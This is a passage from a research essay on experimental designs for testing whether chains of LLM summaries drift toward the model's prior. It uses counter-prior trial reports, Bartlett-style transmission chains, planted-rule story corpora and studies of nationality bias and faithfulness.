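A *base model* has learned to continue text but has not been post-trained to follow requests. If only the instruction-tuned version ends every village story with a moral about community, post-training is probably the cause. A base model may respond to "Summarise this" by continuing the story, so the experimenter can give both versions the story followed by "In one sentence, this story is about" and let them complete it. The effect of post-training will probably depend on the property measured, as it did when Perez and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning.

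Changing the language is easy because it requires no new model. But a different ending in Thai could come from what Thai writers tend to say or from the model's poorer command of Thai. To separate these causes, the experimenter could first measure how accurate the model's single summaries are in each language, then run chains only in languages where they are equally accurate. Comparing the endings also requires translation, which can introduce errors.

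A *date-limited model* is trained only on text written before a certain date. One trained on text from before 1900 might end Marta's story with Providence rewarding patience. If it ended the story with a community working together instead, neither recent web writing nor the output of other language models could explain that ending. This would also be better evidence than agreement between two current models, although a current model was probably trained on many of the same nineteenth-century stories. Two models trained on separate periods, such as before 1900 and after 1950, would share less text, but the later writers had still read earlier ones.

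The date limit is easy to break by accident. A scanned novel may include a modern introduction, and a reprint may carry the wrong date. If a current model writes the examples for instruction tuning, the date-limited model learns its habits too. The experimenter can look for such leaks by testing the model on later events. Less digitised text is available from before 1900, so a date-limited model may also be less capable. A fair comparison needs a second model of the same size, trained on an equal amount of later text.

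One can also keep the same model and choose sources written after its training ended. Mohamed and colleagues used news from 2024 partly to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it. Using later sources prevents a model from recalling the particular article, but not from drawing on what it learned from thousands of older articles like it.

Small models trained from scratch give the experimenter the most control. She could prepare two sets of stories that match except that villages recover in 80% of one set and 20% of the other. She would train several models on each set, because models trained on the same text can still differ by chance. Then she would run chains from a story that doesn't say whether the village recovers. If the final summaries report a recovery about 80% of the time for the first group of models and 20% for the second, the summaries reflect what each group learned.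 If both groups nearly always report a recovery, she should look for a shared cause, such as the prompt.

Such small models may summarise too poorly to represent large ones. If a large language model writes the stories in the controlled corpus, both groups of small models will learn from its prose, and any pattern common to all the stories will look like something the small models developed independently.

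## Source texts that contradict the summariser's expectations

Training small models from scratch lets an experimenter choose the summariser's prior. It is easier to take an existing model and write sources that contradict its prior. Suppose a model's prior is that villages recover. If the village in the source recovers, a summary that reports a recovery could reflect either the source or the prior. If the village empties out, a summary that follows the source will differ from one that follows the prior.

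### A matched pair of trial reports

Suppose an experimenter writes two versions of a report on a trial with 2,000 heart patients, half of whom took a new drug for a year. In the first version, 40 of the patients who took the drug died, compared with 60 of the others, so the drug lowered deaths. The second version swaps the two numbers and replaces "lowered" with "raised", but is otherwise identical. She runs many chains from each version and records, in every round, the share of chains that still match their source on whether the drug lowered or raised deaths.

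She needs both versions to tell the effect of a prior from random error. An operator that wrote "The drug lowered deaths" for any report would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. An operator that made errors at random would lose the result equally often from both, which would not be evidence of a prior. She can use the no-source baseline to check which version contradicts the model's prior. If she invents the drug's name, the model will have no information about that drug, but its prior may still favour trials that report benefits.

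A third version of the report could leave out the result. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar comparison for question answering, using pairs of texts that differ only in whether they contain the information needed for the answer. A faithful model should answer when the information is there and decline when it is missing. A correct answer without the information suggests that the model relied on what it learned in training. If chains that start from the report without a result end with "The drug lowered deaths", the model supplied the result.

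As with other paired sources, the score should separate lost relations from replaced ones. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) sorts summaries of documents that contain false claims into categories, one of which is silent replacement. In its example, the document claims that 2+2=5 and the summary says that a study confirmed 2+2=4. Other categories cover refusing to summarise, treating the document as satire or a thought experiment, and reporting the claim with a separate note that it may be wrong. This last kind of summary keeps the relation, but in a chain the summariser might use the note in the next round as a reason to change the claim.

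### How small losses add up

If each round keeps the relation with probability r, and a lost relation never returns, the share of chains that still have it after n rounds is rⁿ.

| Retention per round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |

Single summaries give poor estimates of these differences. If 95 of 100 single summaries keep the relation, the true rate could plausibly be between 88.7% and 98.4%. After ten rounds, between 30% and 85% of chains would still have the relation intact.

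The calculation also assumes that chains that still have the relation are equally likely to lose it in every round. If 40% of chains lose it in the first round and none lose it afterwards, the share that keeps it is also 60% after ten rounds. After 50 rounds the share is still 60%, whereas the calculation gives 8%.

A lost relation can also return if the model sometimes reverses the result. Suppose it changes "raised" to "lowered" with probability 0.05 per round, and "lowered" to "raised" with probability 0.01. Of the chains that began with "raised", 62% have that word after ten rounds and 20% after 50. Of those that began with "lowered", 8% have "raised" after ten rounds and 16% after 50. The gap between the two groups after n rounds is 0.94ⁿ, so it falls from 54 percentage points after ten rounds to less than five after 50. By then, the final text is very weak evidence of which report the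 chain began with.

### Bartlett's chains

Psychologists tried something similar long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett of Cambridge described how English readers retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. Two young men meet a party of warriors in a canoe, and one of them joins their raid. An enemy shoots him, but he feels no pain and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

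In Bartlett's chains, each person read the previous person's version and then wrote it out from memory. The story became shorter and more conventional. By the tenth version in one chain, the supernatural elements had disappeared, leaving an ordinary tale of a fight and a death. Bartlett proposed that people rebuild a story using *schemas*, organised knowledge from past experience. Schemas play much the same role as a prior.

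Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett did not think memory always distorts, though psychologists often credit him with that view. His theory implies that people should remember some material fairly well, and *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* tested this with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a legend about a passenger who turns out to be a ghost. Over five retellings, people preserved it better than "The War of the Ghosts". But anyone who already knew the legend could have filled gaps from memory, so we cannot tell how much of what survived came from the text. A better test would be to change one event in the legend and check whether later tellers change it back.

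Bartlett also had the same people recall a story several times, and found that their errors grew. Bergman and Roediger note in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* that earlier attempts to replicate this had failed. They followed his procedure more closely, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found that distortion did grow. *Sociocultural mediators of remembering* reports comparable changes when 20 people worked in pairs to recall the story.

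*Bartlett revisited* (2014) used lists of words to compare chains of people with individuals who recalled the same list repeatedly. The chains of people forgot more, and a smaller share of what they recalled was correct. A chain of summaries is more like a chain of people, because the model has no memory of earlier rounds.

### Stereotypes, names and nationalities

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran the closest ChatGPT experiment to Bartlett's, reported in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They used the January 2023 version and stories from five earlier studies with people. They asked the model to shorten each story and allowed it to omit information. For each study, they ran five chains of three rounds.

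In one story, a wife cooks dinner for her husband's boss, which fits a gender stereotype, and goes out for drinks with friends beforehand, which does not. ChatGPT kept about six percentage points more of the stereotypical details and favoured them from the first round. People had shown the same preference over whole chains, but in the early rounds they had favoured the details that broke the stereotype.

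Another story contained ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT mostly resolved these negatively. In all five studies, most of the changes happened in the first round, and the text was broadly stable after that.

Stereotype may not be the only reason for the difference between going for drinks and cooking dinner, since the dinner may matter more to the plot. Swapping the husband and the wife would separate the two explanations. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) uses this kind of swap to separate bias already in a news article from bias the summariser adds. It replaces the names and pronouns in the article with male or female ones and compares the summaries.

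Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state the person's nationality, and replaced the person's name with that of someone from another country. For example, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara but left the description of him as a former French champion. A summary by BART, a language model from before ChatGPT, included the claim that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

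This experiment is unusually strong because Ladhak and colleagues measured the prior separately. They gave each model a name with no biography and had it complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of". If the prior caused the errors in the summaries, the errors should be most common where the model links names to countries most reliably.

| Origin of the new name | BART guesses the country from the name alone | BART's summaries give the wrong nationality | PEGASUS guesses the country | PEGASUS's summaries give the wrong nationality |
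|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 14% | 2.8% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 55% | 13.1% | 19% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71% | 27.1% | 44% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35% | 3.7% | 16% | 1.6% |

Across countries, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. PEGASUS made fewer errors, partly because it copied much longer passages from the source. Training BART on cleaner collections of summaries also reduced the errors, but the correlation rose above 0.9, so the remaining errors still followed the prior.

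BART's training data probably included Wikipedia, and the model might have memorised facts about the real people, so Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The error rates were still 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French.

These were single summaries, and a chain would probably produce more such errors. Once a summary calls Tsukahara Japanese, nothing in its text would lead a later round to correct the mistake. If a summary drops the nationality but keeps the name, a later round can still add "Japanese" based on it.

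A score based on one stated fact can miss subtler effects. *AdvSumm* (2025), which proposes a training method to reduce bias in summaries, uses both the nationality test and a test of political framing. In the framing test, the bias lies in the choice of language across a whole document, so a summary could be slanted even if every fact in it were correct.

In *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, Song, Park and colleagues (2024) tested BART and PEGASUS on documents that conflicted with the models' learned knowledge. A model's accuracy on the original documents was not strongly correlated with how well it summarised the conflicting ones.

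### Writing an unlikely sentence

If a source contradicts the summariser's expectations, a faithful summary has to contain an unlikely statement. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training would make unlikely text harder for models to produce, even when only one answer is correct. They had GPT-4 reverse lists of words. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was a probable sentence, but only 53% when the sentence was improbable. On a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%.

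Errors of this kind can be fluent, which leaves a reader who sees only the output with no reason to suspect a mistake. In one cipher problem, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

The probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the output. This does little to protect an unlikely statement in a chain of summaries, because the model has to write the statement again in every round.

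In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better on the cipher, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more words to reason when the answer was improbable. Much stronger models have since replaced o1. Summarising is also easier in one respect than decoding a cipher, because the model can copy the unlikely statement from the text.

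### Newer tests of text against learned knowledge

Most recent tests of this conflict use questions instead of summaries. For *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote texts that supported false answers to about 1,000 school science questions, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt told each model to use only the information in the text. Without any text, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With a misleading text, it gave the answer the text supported only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling helped only slightly.

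Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) report contrary results in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 questions about medical treatments, along with reports of the trials that answer them, and replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the answer was uncertain.

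The models overwhelmingly accepted the evidence in the trial reports, whatever the treatment, but were more likely to answer that the effect was uncertain when they weren't given the reports. Even when Mo and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments.

The two tests set up different conflicts. In *FaithEval*, the true answer is among the options, and most models know it. In the medical questions, a model that reads about a trial of ladders may know that ladders are not a treatment, but it has no competing figure for how well they work. It can also answer with an ordinary word such as "higher", whereas a summary would have to state that ladders improved the outcome. A model that does well on the medical questions might therefore still change the result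 when it writes a summary.

Some models accepted the evidence by reinterpreting it. One reasoned that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. A summary using this reading could keep the direction of the result but change what the trial was about, so the score should check both items in the relation.

Stating a surprising fact is also easier than reasoning from it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models problems that required combining new information in the prompt with what they already knew. The models often used only what they already knew. A summariser might likewise report that the drug raised deaths and still recommend wider use.

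Making models more truthful may worsen this conflict. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making a model more factually accurate can make it less faithful to the text in front of it. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented content, notes the same tension. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* attributes silent corrections in summaries to alignment training, the stage meant to make models behave as their developers intend. A newer model could therefore be more reliable on ordinary sources but worse on those that contradict its expectations.

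### What can spoil the test

A summariser may keep a surprising result because it is newsworthy. This could explain the retellings in which people favoured details that broke a stereotype. In another of Acerbi and Stubbersfield's studies, ChatGPT kept warnings about a product far more often than neutral statements. A finding that a drug raises deaths is both surprising and alarming, so a summariser might keep it because it is alarming, which could hide the effect of the prior.

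The experimenter can separate surprise from alarm by adding a second pair of reports in which the alarming result is the expected one. In this invented example, the numbers are retention rates per round:

| What the patients were exposed to | Deaths fell | Deaths rose |
|---|---|---|
| A heart drug | 0.95 (expected, reassuring) | 0.95 (surprising, alarming) |
| Cigarette smoke | 0.91 (surprising, reassuring) | 0.99 (expected, alarming) |

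The reports on smoke show that expected results and alarming results both survive summarisation better. The two effects cancelled out in the drug reports, so expectation seems to make no difference when those are considered alone. After ten rounds, 90% of the chains that began with smoke raising deaths would still contain the original result, compared with 39% of those that began with smoke lowering deaths.

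A surprising result may attract the summariser's attention even if it is not alarming. Reversals are clearer evidence of the prior than omissions, because a preference for newsworthy results could explain why a summary mentions or omits a result, but not why it changes "raised" to "lowered".

The model may also treat the surprising statement as an error, which can be reasonable. Suppose that 1% of similar drugs raise deaths, the rest lower them, and 1% of reports misprint the direction of the result. If a report says that a drug raised deaths, the drug is as likely to be a helpful one reported wrongly as a harmful one reported correctly. If the report says "raised" twice, with independent chances of a misprint, the odds are 99 to 1 that the drug raised deaths.

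Repeating a surprising result makes the source harder to dismiss. Both versions of the source must repeat their result equally often, since repetition helps any content survive. Repetition helps less as the chain proceeds, because once the summary is down to one sentence, the model receives a single surprising claim with no supporting numbers.

The model may also take an implausible text for fiction or satire. Mild contradictions, such as a trial in which a promising drug did harm, reduce this risk because they are believable.

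The prompt also affects the result. An instruction to preserve every claim, like the one GPT-5.5 received when polishing abstracts, could produce high retention that is weak evidence of what a bare "Summarise this" would preserve. People who retold the Vanishing Hitchhiker also recalled it better for a strict audience than for a lenient one. Instructions to watch for problems can affect normal texts too. When Ming and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer "conflict" if a text contradicted itself, its accuracy on normal texts fell from 90% to 85%. The test should therefore use the same prompt as the summaries it is meant to explain.

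### Why success says more than failure

If the chains from both trial reports keep the relation stated in their own report, the relation in the final summaries depends on the source. As with any measure of source dependence, this result applies only to the feature the experimenter varied.

A failure on a counter-prior source is harder to interpret, because it does not show that ordinary summaries come from the prior. One operator might copy results from the source unless they look wrong, while another always writes what it expects. Both would wrongly report that the harmful drug lowered deaths. On an ordinary report, both would write a correct summary, but only the first would take the result from the text.

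Researchers can distinguish these operators by using sources on subjects about which the model has no strong expectation, such as an invented treatment (like the "blirbex" that Mo and colleagues used) or an event from after the model's training ended. The first operator would keep whichever result the source gave, while the second would produce the same result for both versions.

The experimenter can also vary how strongly the source contradicts the prior. Song and colleagues built training examples with an adjustable degree of conflict, and a test could do the same. In one report the drug might lower deaths by slightly less than expected, in another it might make no difference, and in others it might raise deaths by 5% or 50%. If the chains distort only the most extreme results, the model is probably correcting what look like errors. If they also pull results that are only slightly unexpected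 towards the expected figure, the prior probably affects ordinary summaries too.

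## Test corpora with a known hidden variable

A counter-prior source reverses a result that the text states openly. But an abstraction is often left unstated, such as a pattern across many scenes or stories. An experimenter can plant such a pattern, so that she knows the right answer, and then test whether repeated summarising picks it up.

### Nine villages and one rule

Suppose each source text is a collection of nine short stories about nine villages. In each story, blight strikes and the villagers either share their seed or keep it to themselves. The village then recovers or empties out. The hidden variable, which no story mentions, is whether sharing helps or harms the villages in that collection. If sharing helps, villages that share tend to recover and the others tend to empty out. If it harms, the pattern is reversed.

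1. A random number generator picks the rule for each collection, with equal chances. A coin flip decides whether each village shares, and the village's fate follows the rule with probability s.
2. A language model receives the two facts about each village, but not the rule, and writes the stories.
3. An independent decoder reads the stories and tries to work out the rule.
4. The experimenter runs several chains of summaries from each collection.
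5. A judge who does not know the rule records whether each final summary states it, states its opposite, states some other rule or states none.

The coin flips keep the overall recovery rate at one half under either rule, so counting the word "recovered" does not help identify the rule. Given the rule, the stories are independent, so the rule is close to a natural latent over groups of stories when the signal is strong.

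The decoder can be a few people who note whether each village shared and whether it recovered, then count which rule fits more of the nine stories. Its accuracy depends on the strength of the signal:

| Chance that a story follows the rule (s) | Best possible accuracy of the decoder |
|---|---|
| 50% (no planted rule) | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

If the decoder's accuracy is well below these figures, the writer has not stated the facts clearly enough, and a summariser's failure to find the rule should not count against it. Accuracy well above them would suggest that the stories leak the rule. For example, a writer with access to the rule might add "because they had shared" to many stories, and the summariser would only have to copy the phrase.

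The judge should score every round, because a chain may never find the rule, or may find it and lose it later. If the first summary states the rule 80% of the time and each later round keeps it 95% of the time, about half of the chains still state it after ten rounds.

### False positives

Collections with s at 50% contain no planted rule. The *false-positive rate* is the share of these collections whose summaries state a rule anyway, and the experimenter should measure it separately for each rule. "A community overcomes hardship by working together" is close to saying that sharing helps, so a lenient judge might count it. If 40% of the final summaries include a statement like this when no rule is planted, and 45% do when the sharing rule is planted, the rule has made very little difference.

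In 18% of random collections, at least seven of the nine stories fit the same rule by chance. A summary that reports such a pattern describes the stories correctly, even though nobody planted it. These chance patterns are rarer in longer collections.

A small test can easily miss a false-positive rate that matters. If none of 50 collections without a rule produces a false positive, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Suppose one in ten real collections contains such a rule. If the summariser reports a rule for 80% of those and 10% of the others, only 47% of the summaries that report a rule are right.

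*Decoy variables* test for another kind of mistake, claiming that a variable is connected with the outcome when it isn't. A decoy, such as whether the village has a church bell, varies from story to story but has no connection with the outcome. With 20 decoys and a 5% chance of a false claim about each, 64% of summaries would contain at least one false claim if the errors were independent. Testing for statistical significance is not enough to rule such claims out. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that identified "I ask unanimous consent", a stock phrase of parliamentary procedure, as a strong sign of a Republican speaker in Congress. The p-value was below 0.001, but the paper's own system rejected the pattern as spurious.

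### Expected and unexpected rules, strong and weak signals

Most people, and probably most language models, would predict that sharing helps. The experimenter can check whether the summariser does by asking it before it sees any stories. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) uses this kind of prompt to have a model give each claim about neural network design a probability from 0 to 100.

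Suppose the summariser gives "sharing helps" a prior probability of 0.8, knows how strong the signal is, and states whichever rule is more probable after reading the nine stories. With a strong signal (s = 90%), each story that fits a rule multiplies the odds in its favour by 9. With a weak one (s = 60%), it multiplies them by only 1.5. The summariser starts at 4 to 1 against "sharing harms". Under the weak signal, six stories for that rule and three against give a factor of 1.5³, or 3.4, which is too little. Seven against two give 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which is enough. The chance that the summary states the planted rule is then:

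| Planted rule | Strong signal | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing helps (expected) | 99.9% | 97% |
| Sharing harms (unexpected) | 99.9% | 23% |

The decoder in the previous table gets either rule right 73% of the time when the signal is weak, so the low 23% comes from the prior. The 97% is no more impressive, because a summariser that still assumed a weak signal would write "sharing helps" 91% of the time on collections with no rule at all.

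An experimenter who planted only the expected rule would see almost perfect scores at both strengths and could not distinguish this summariser from one that wrote "sharing helps" without reading the stories. The strong, unexpected rule distinguishes them because the second summariser would score zero, but it would not reveal that the first has a prior. The weak signal reveals the prior and allows an estimate of it. If the summariser abandons "sharing helps" at seven contrary stories but not at six, its prior odds are between 3.4 and 7.6 to 1, which is a probability between 0.77 and 0.88. This test cannot distinguish a belief that sharing helps from a preference for reporting that it does.

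Real models can also give no rule at all, and a cautious model may do so whenever the signal is weak. It would then miss both rules about equally often, whereas a model whose prior favours one rule mainly misses the other.

### Benchmarks with planted patterns

Researchers have built several benchmarks in which models must find a planted pattern. In most work on planted text so far, the models could reread the data, so the results show whether they can find a pattern but not whether it would survive a chain of summaries.

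*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used texts about college applicants, voters, shoe buyers and others. A language model wrote phrases and templates, and a program combined them into texts and assigned each text an outcome by a hidden rule. In the simplest case, students with an A in maths were admitted and all others were rejected. The researchers could make the rule harder to find by flipping some outcomes, adding irrelevant features, requiring several features together, or only hinting at a feature. They scored each set of proposed hypotheses by the share of true features it contained, multiplied by how accurately it described those features' effects.

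| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 (a version distilled into Llama 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, no noise, no distractors | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Noisy outcomes | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Distractor features | 41.7% | 38.3% |

When the rules combined three or four features, the best score was 38.8%. These models are now old, but OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 averaged only 0.52 on a subset of the tasks.

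Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the no-source baseline, in which models proposed rules from the task description without seeing any data. All the models scored above 50% at the easiest level of the college admission and shoe sales tasks, but stayed below 20% on the election and personality tasks. Much of the recovery on the first two tasks could therefore have come from the prior. For elections, the program could draw each phrase's weight at random, so a phrase that sounds Democratic might count towards a Republican vote, and general knowledge would be little help.

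The researchers then inverted the admission rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. With few features, every model except GPT-4o-mini still found the rule. With more features or more complicated rules, the average fell below 15%. This resembles the two-by-two example, where a prior does little damage until the evidence becomes hard to read.

The recovery score in *HypoBench* rewards true rules but doesn't penalise false ones, so a model could score well by proposing many rules. Liu and colleagues recognise this, and their primary measure is how well the hypotheses predict new cases. GPT-4o judged the matches, and it agreed with people 89% of the time on whether a feature matched.

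Judging matches is harder when a collection contains many patterns. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) plants 351 mechanisms in large data tables and notes that a proposal can be valid without being one of them. A proposal can also name the right variables but get the direction or size of the effect wrong. For the village stories, "sharing affects recovery" would be incomplete because it gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

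Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, used a more tempting decoy. They generated 300 pairs of text collections that differed in two ways. For example, one collection was mostly about sport and entirely in English, while the other was mostly about art and entirely in French. The instructions asked for the difference in topic, which held for between 60% and 100% of the texts. The difference in language was the decoy, and it always held for all of them.

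GPT-4 proposed descriptions of the difference, and another model checked each one against the texts. The best description matched the planted one 27% of the time. Accuracy fell to 15% without the stated goal, to 8% without the check and to 5% without either. Some of the loss without the goal is unavoidable, because "one collection is in English" is then as valid an answer as any other. The decoy in this test is a real difference that the experimenters did not ask about, so a summary that reports it is accurate but reflects a different standard of what matters, whereas a summary that reports the church bells contains an invented detail.

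On real text collections, where nobody knew the answers, Zhong and colleagues controlled false positives statistically. They chose 21 of their system's 3,296 discoveries and had people check them on texts the system had not seen. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps every result up to the last one whose p-value is no greater than its rank divided by the number of tests, times the acceptable share of false discoveries. With a limit of 10%, it kept 13. On average, no more than about one of those should be false, but the guarantee does not cover the thousands they did not check.

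### Planted grammars and useful summaries

In 2026, researchers interested in the oversight of automated AI research had models summarise artificial languages with known grammar rules. A program built 48 languages from rules found in real ones, giving each some common rules and some rare exceptions. Claude models read 100 translated phrases per language and wrote short summaries of the grammar. Gemma 3 12B, a much weaker model, then used a summary and a glossary to translate 40 new phrases, and the researchers scored each summary by how well Gemma translated with it.

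The program that built the languages supplied answer keys for both the rules and the translations, so a summary could be checked for accuracy as well as usefulness. A more accurate text was not always more useful. With the best summary by Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma got 43% of the translations right, about as many as with all 100 examples (40%). The complete and correct rulebook helped Gemma less than that summary, because Opus phrased the rules in a way Gemma could apply. A summary of the wrong language helped no more than the glossary alone, so the benefit depended on the source.

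When the researchers gave half of the example phrases a wrong word order, Opus often declined to state any order, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued to state one. The correct order still appeared in about half of the examples, and each of the five wrong orders appeared in about a tenth. A decoder that counted the orders would have found the correct one, so under the scoring proposed for the village stories, Opus missed a recoverable variable.

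The experiment used one round of summarising and did not test grammars that contradict what models expect. The researchers drew the rules from real languages because models know a lot about them. In one printed example, the language's word order was object, subject, verb, but Claude Haiku 4.5 described it as subject, verb, object, the order of English. The model's prior could explain this error, but one language is far too little evidence.

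### A variable planted by steering

A planted variable can also be too subtle for a reader to notice. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, write ordinary-looking documents while a program pushed the model's activations in one of eight directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of components, each tending to respond to one kind of content. Jerpelea picked eight that were unrelated to one another and hard to recognise in the text.

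The program arranged the eight directions in a ring. At each token it kept the current direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average. The hidden variable is the direction in use at each token.

An ideal decoder can compute the probability b_t(j) that direction j is in use at token t:

b_t(j) ∝ Σ b_{t−1}(i) × T(i, j) × P_j(x_t)

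The sum runs over the eight possible previous directions i. T(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j, and P_j(x_t) is the probability that Gemma, pushed in direction j, would write token x_t after the text so far. This decoder is given the full process that generated the text, yet it identifies the direction only 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Its accuracy is limited because each token supplies only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence. Over 20 tokens that adds up to roughly 1.4 to 2.9 bits, less than the 3 bits needed to identify one of eight directions.

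Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model on 400,000 of these documents. The model was not given the directions, but a linear readout of its activations identified the current one 57.7% of the time. Jerpelea trained a second model on text in which the direction jumped at random to any of the other seven. Its readout was right 52% of the time on the original documents, so most of the recovery came from recognising the directions and only a little from learning how they follow one another. A third model, trained on text without steering, also did better than chance, because the eight features occur in ordinary writing.

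The evidence for the ring itself is less straightforward. Jerpelea averaged the first model's activations for each direction and plotted the eight averages in the two dimensions where they varied most. They formed a ring in the right order. However, just after a switch the activations still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before each document's first switch, the ring disappeared from the plot. It was still present in a plane that explained less of the variance between the averages (38%). The true order fitted better there than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, and it did not stand out in the two comparison models. Jerpelea suggests that ordinary features of language account for most of the model's activations and this variable for only a small part.

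The experiment tests what the small model represents internally and involves no summaries. A model may track a variable that it cannot put into words. These eight directions would be a poor test of summaries, because even a perfect summariser might have no name for them. The ideal decoder and the comparison models would still be useful. A corpus in which villages share and recover equally often, but with no connection between the two, plays the same role as the random jumps.

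### Summaries checked against a telescope

Some real texts describe things that instruments have measured, and those measurements can replace a planted variable. In *Encoding and Understanding Astrophysical Information in Large Language Model-Generated Summaries*, McCormick and Martínez-Galarza (2025) had GPT-4o-mini summarise papers about objects observed by the Chandra X-ray telescope. They embedded each summary and checked whether objects with similar summaries also had similar measurements. They scored this using each object's ten nearest neighbours, with a maximum score of 1.

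| Measurement | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of high-energy and low-energy X-rays | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Slope of the X-ray spectrum | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Variability over time | 0.63 | 0.999 |

The summaries usually did not give the measured values, so McCormick and Martínez-Galarza conclude that the language itself contained information about the physics. They do not report the score with the measurements shuffled among the objects. That score could be high if most objects had similar values.

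The model's prior could also easily produce a match between the embeddings and the measurements. Both prompts gave the model the object's type and told it to write about that type in general if a paper didn't mention the object. One of the printed summaries describes what early-type stars are usually like and states that the text gives no figures. Objects of one type tend to have similar measurements, so the type alone could make their summaries similar. McCormick and Martínez-Galarza suggest that the model may have learned which values are typical of a type. Comparing only objects of the same type would show whether the summaries carry information beyond the type. An appendix also describes the measurements as "included in the embeddings and metadata files". If the embedded text contained them, the embeddings could match the measurements regardless of what the summaries said.

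### When the writer and the summariser think alike

In the village experiment, a language model writes the stories, and it may share the summariser's expectations. This matters most if the model also chooses the value of the hidden variable. Suppose it chooses among four themes, picking community 60% of the time, sacrifice 20%, and ambition and revenge 10% each. A summariser that ignores the text and names themes with the same frequencies will be right 42% of the time, which could be mistaken for recovering the theme from the text. If a random number generator gives each theme an equal chance instead, that summariser will be right 25% of the time, however often it names each theme. In the synthetic part of *DiscoveryBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark built on tables of data, language models use their general knowledge to invent the hypotheses, so another model might guess some of them from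 the variable names.

The writer can also weaken a signal that is unlikely under its prior. Suppose half the villages share their seed and the rule is meant to hold in 90% of the stories, but the writer lets one in five of the villages that should share and then empty out survive instead. "Sharing helps" would then hold in 91% of the stories in its collections and "sharing harms" in only 81%. The summariser would seem worse at recovering the unexpected rule partly because the text contained less evidence for it. The experimenter should therefore match the two rules by the strength that the independent decoder measures, and the decoder should not be a model from the same family as the writer. Using people avoids the problem but costs more.

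Even a perfectly planted rule may have little in common with the abstractions in real writing. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that controlled synthetic settings simplify real observations, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that their synthetic scores predict success at real discovery. The mechanisms in *Searching for What Matters* keep the variable names and distributions of a real dataset, so they look more realistic, but somebody still designed the connections between the variables.

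The rule about seed is easy to find in one respect, because each village is a separate case and the cases differ in the relevant way. A summariser that passes this test must still have some bias towards simple rules, since the nine stories also fit countless complicated ones. The quarrel in the bakery story is a single case, which runs through one year in one town and is hard to separate from the rescue. A summariser that finds every planted rule might still leave the quarrel out.

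## Whether a prior learned from the world removes the distinction

A summariser that finds a planted rule must have some bias towards simple rules. It may have acquired that bias from text about a world in which simple rules often hold, which raises an objection to contrasting the prior with the world. A language model is trained on a vast amount of writing about real things. If its prior favours recovery for villages because most villages do recover, a chain of summaries that ends at the prior also ends at a fact about villages. On this view, a stable summary reveals the world through the prior, so the two are not alternatives.

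Several results suggest that every summariser needs a prior. If some didn't, we could treat the prior as a flaw to remove, and the objection would be weaker.

### No summariser is free of bias

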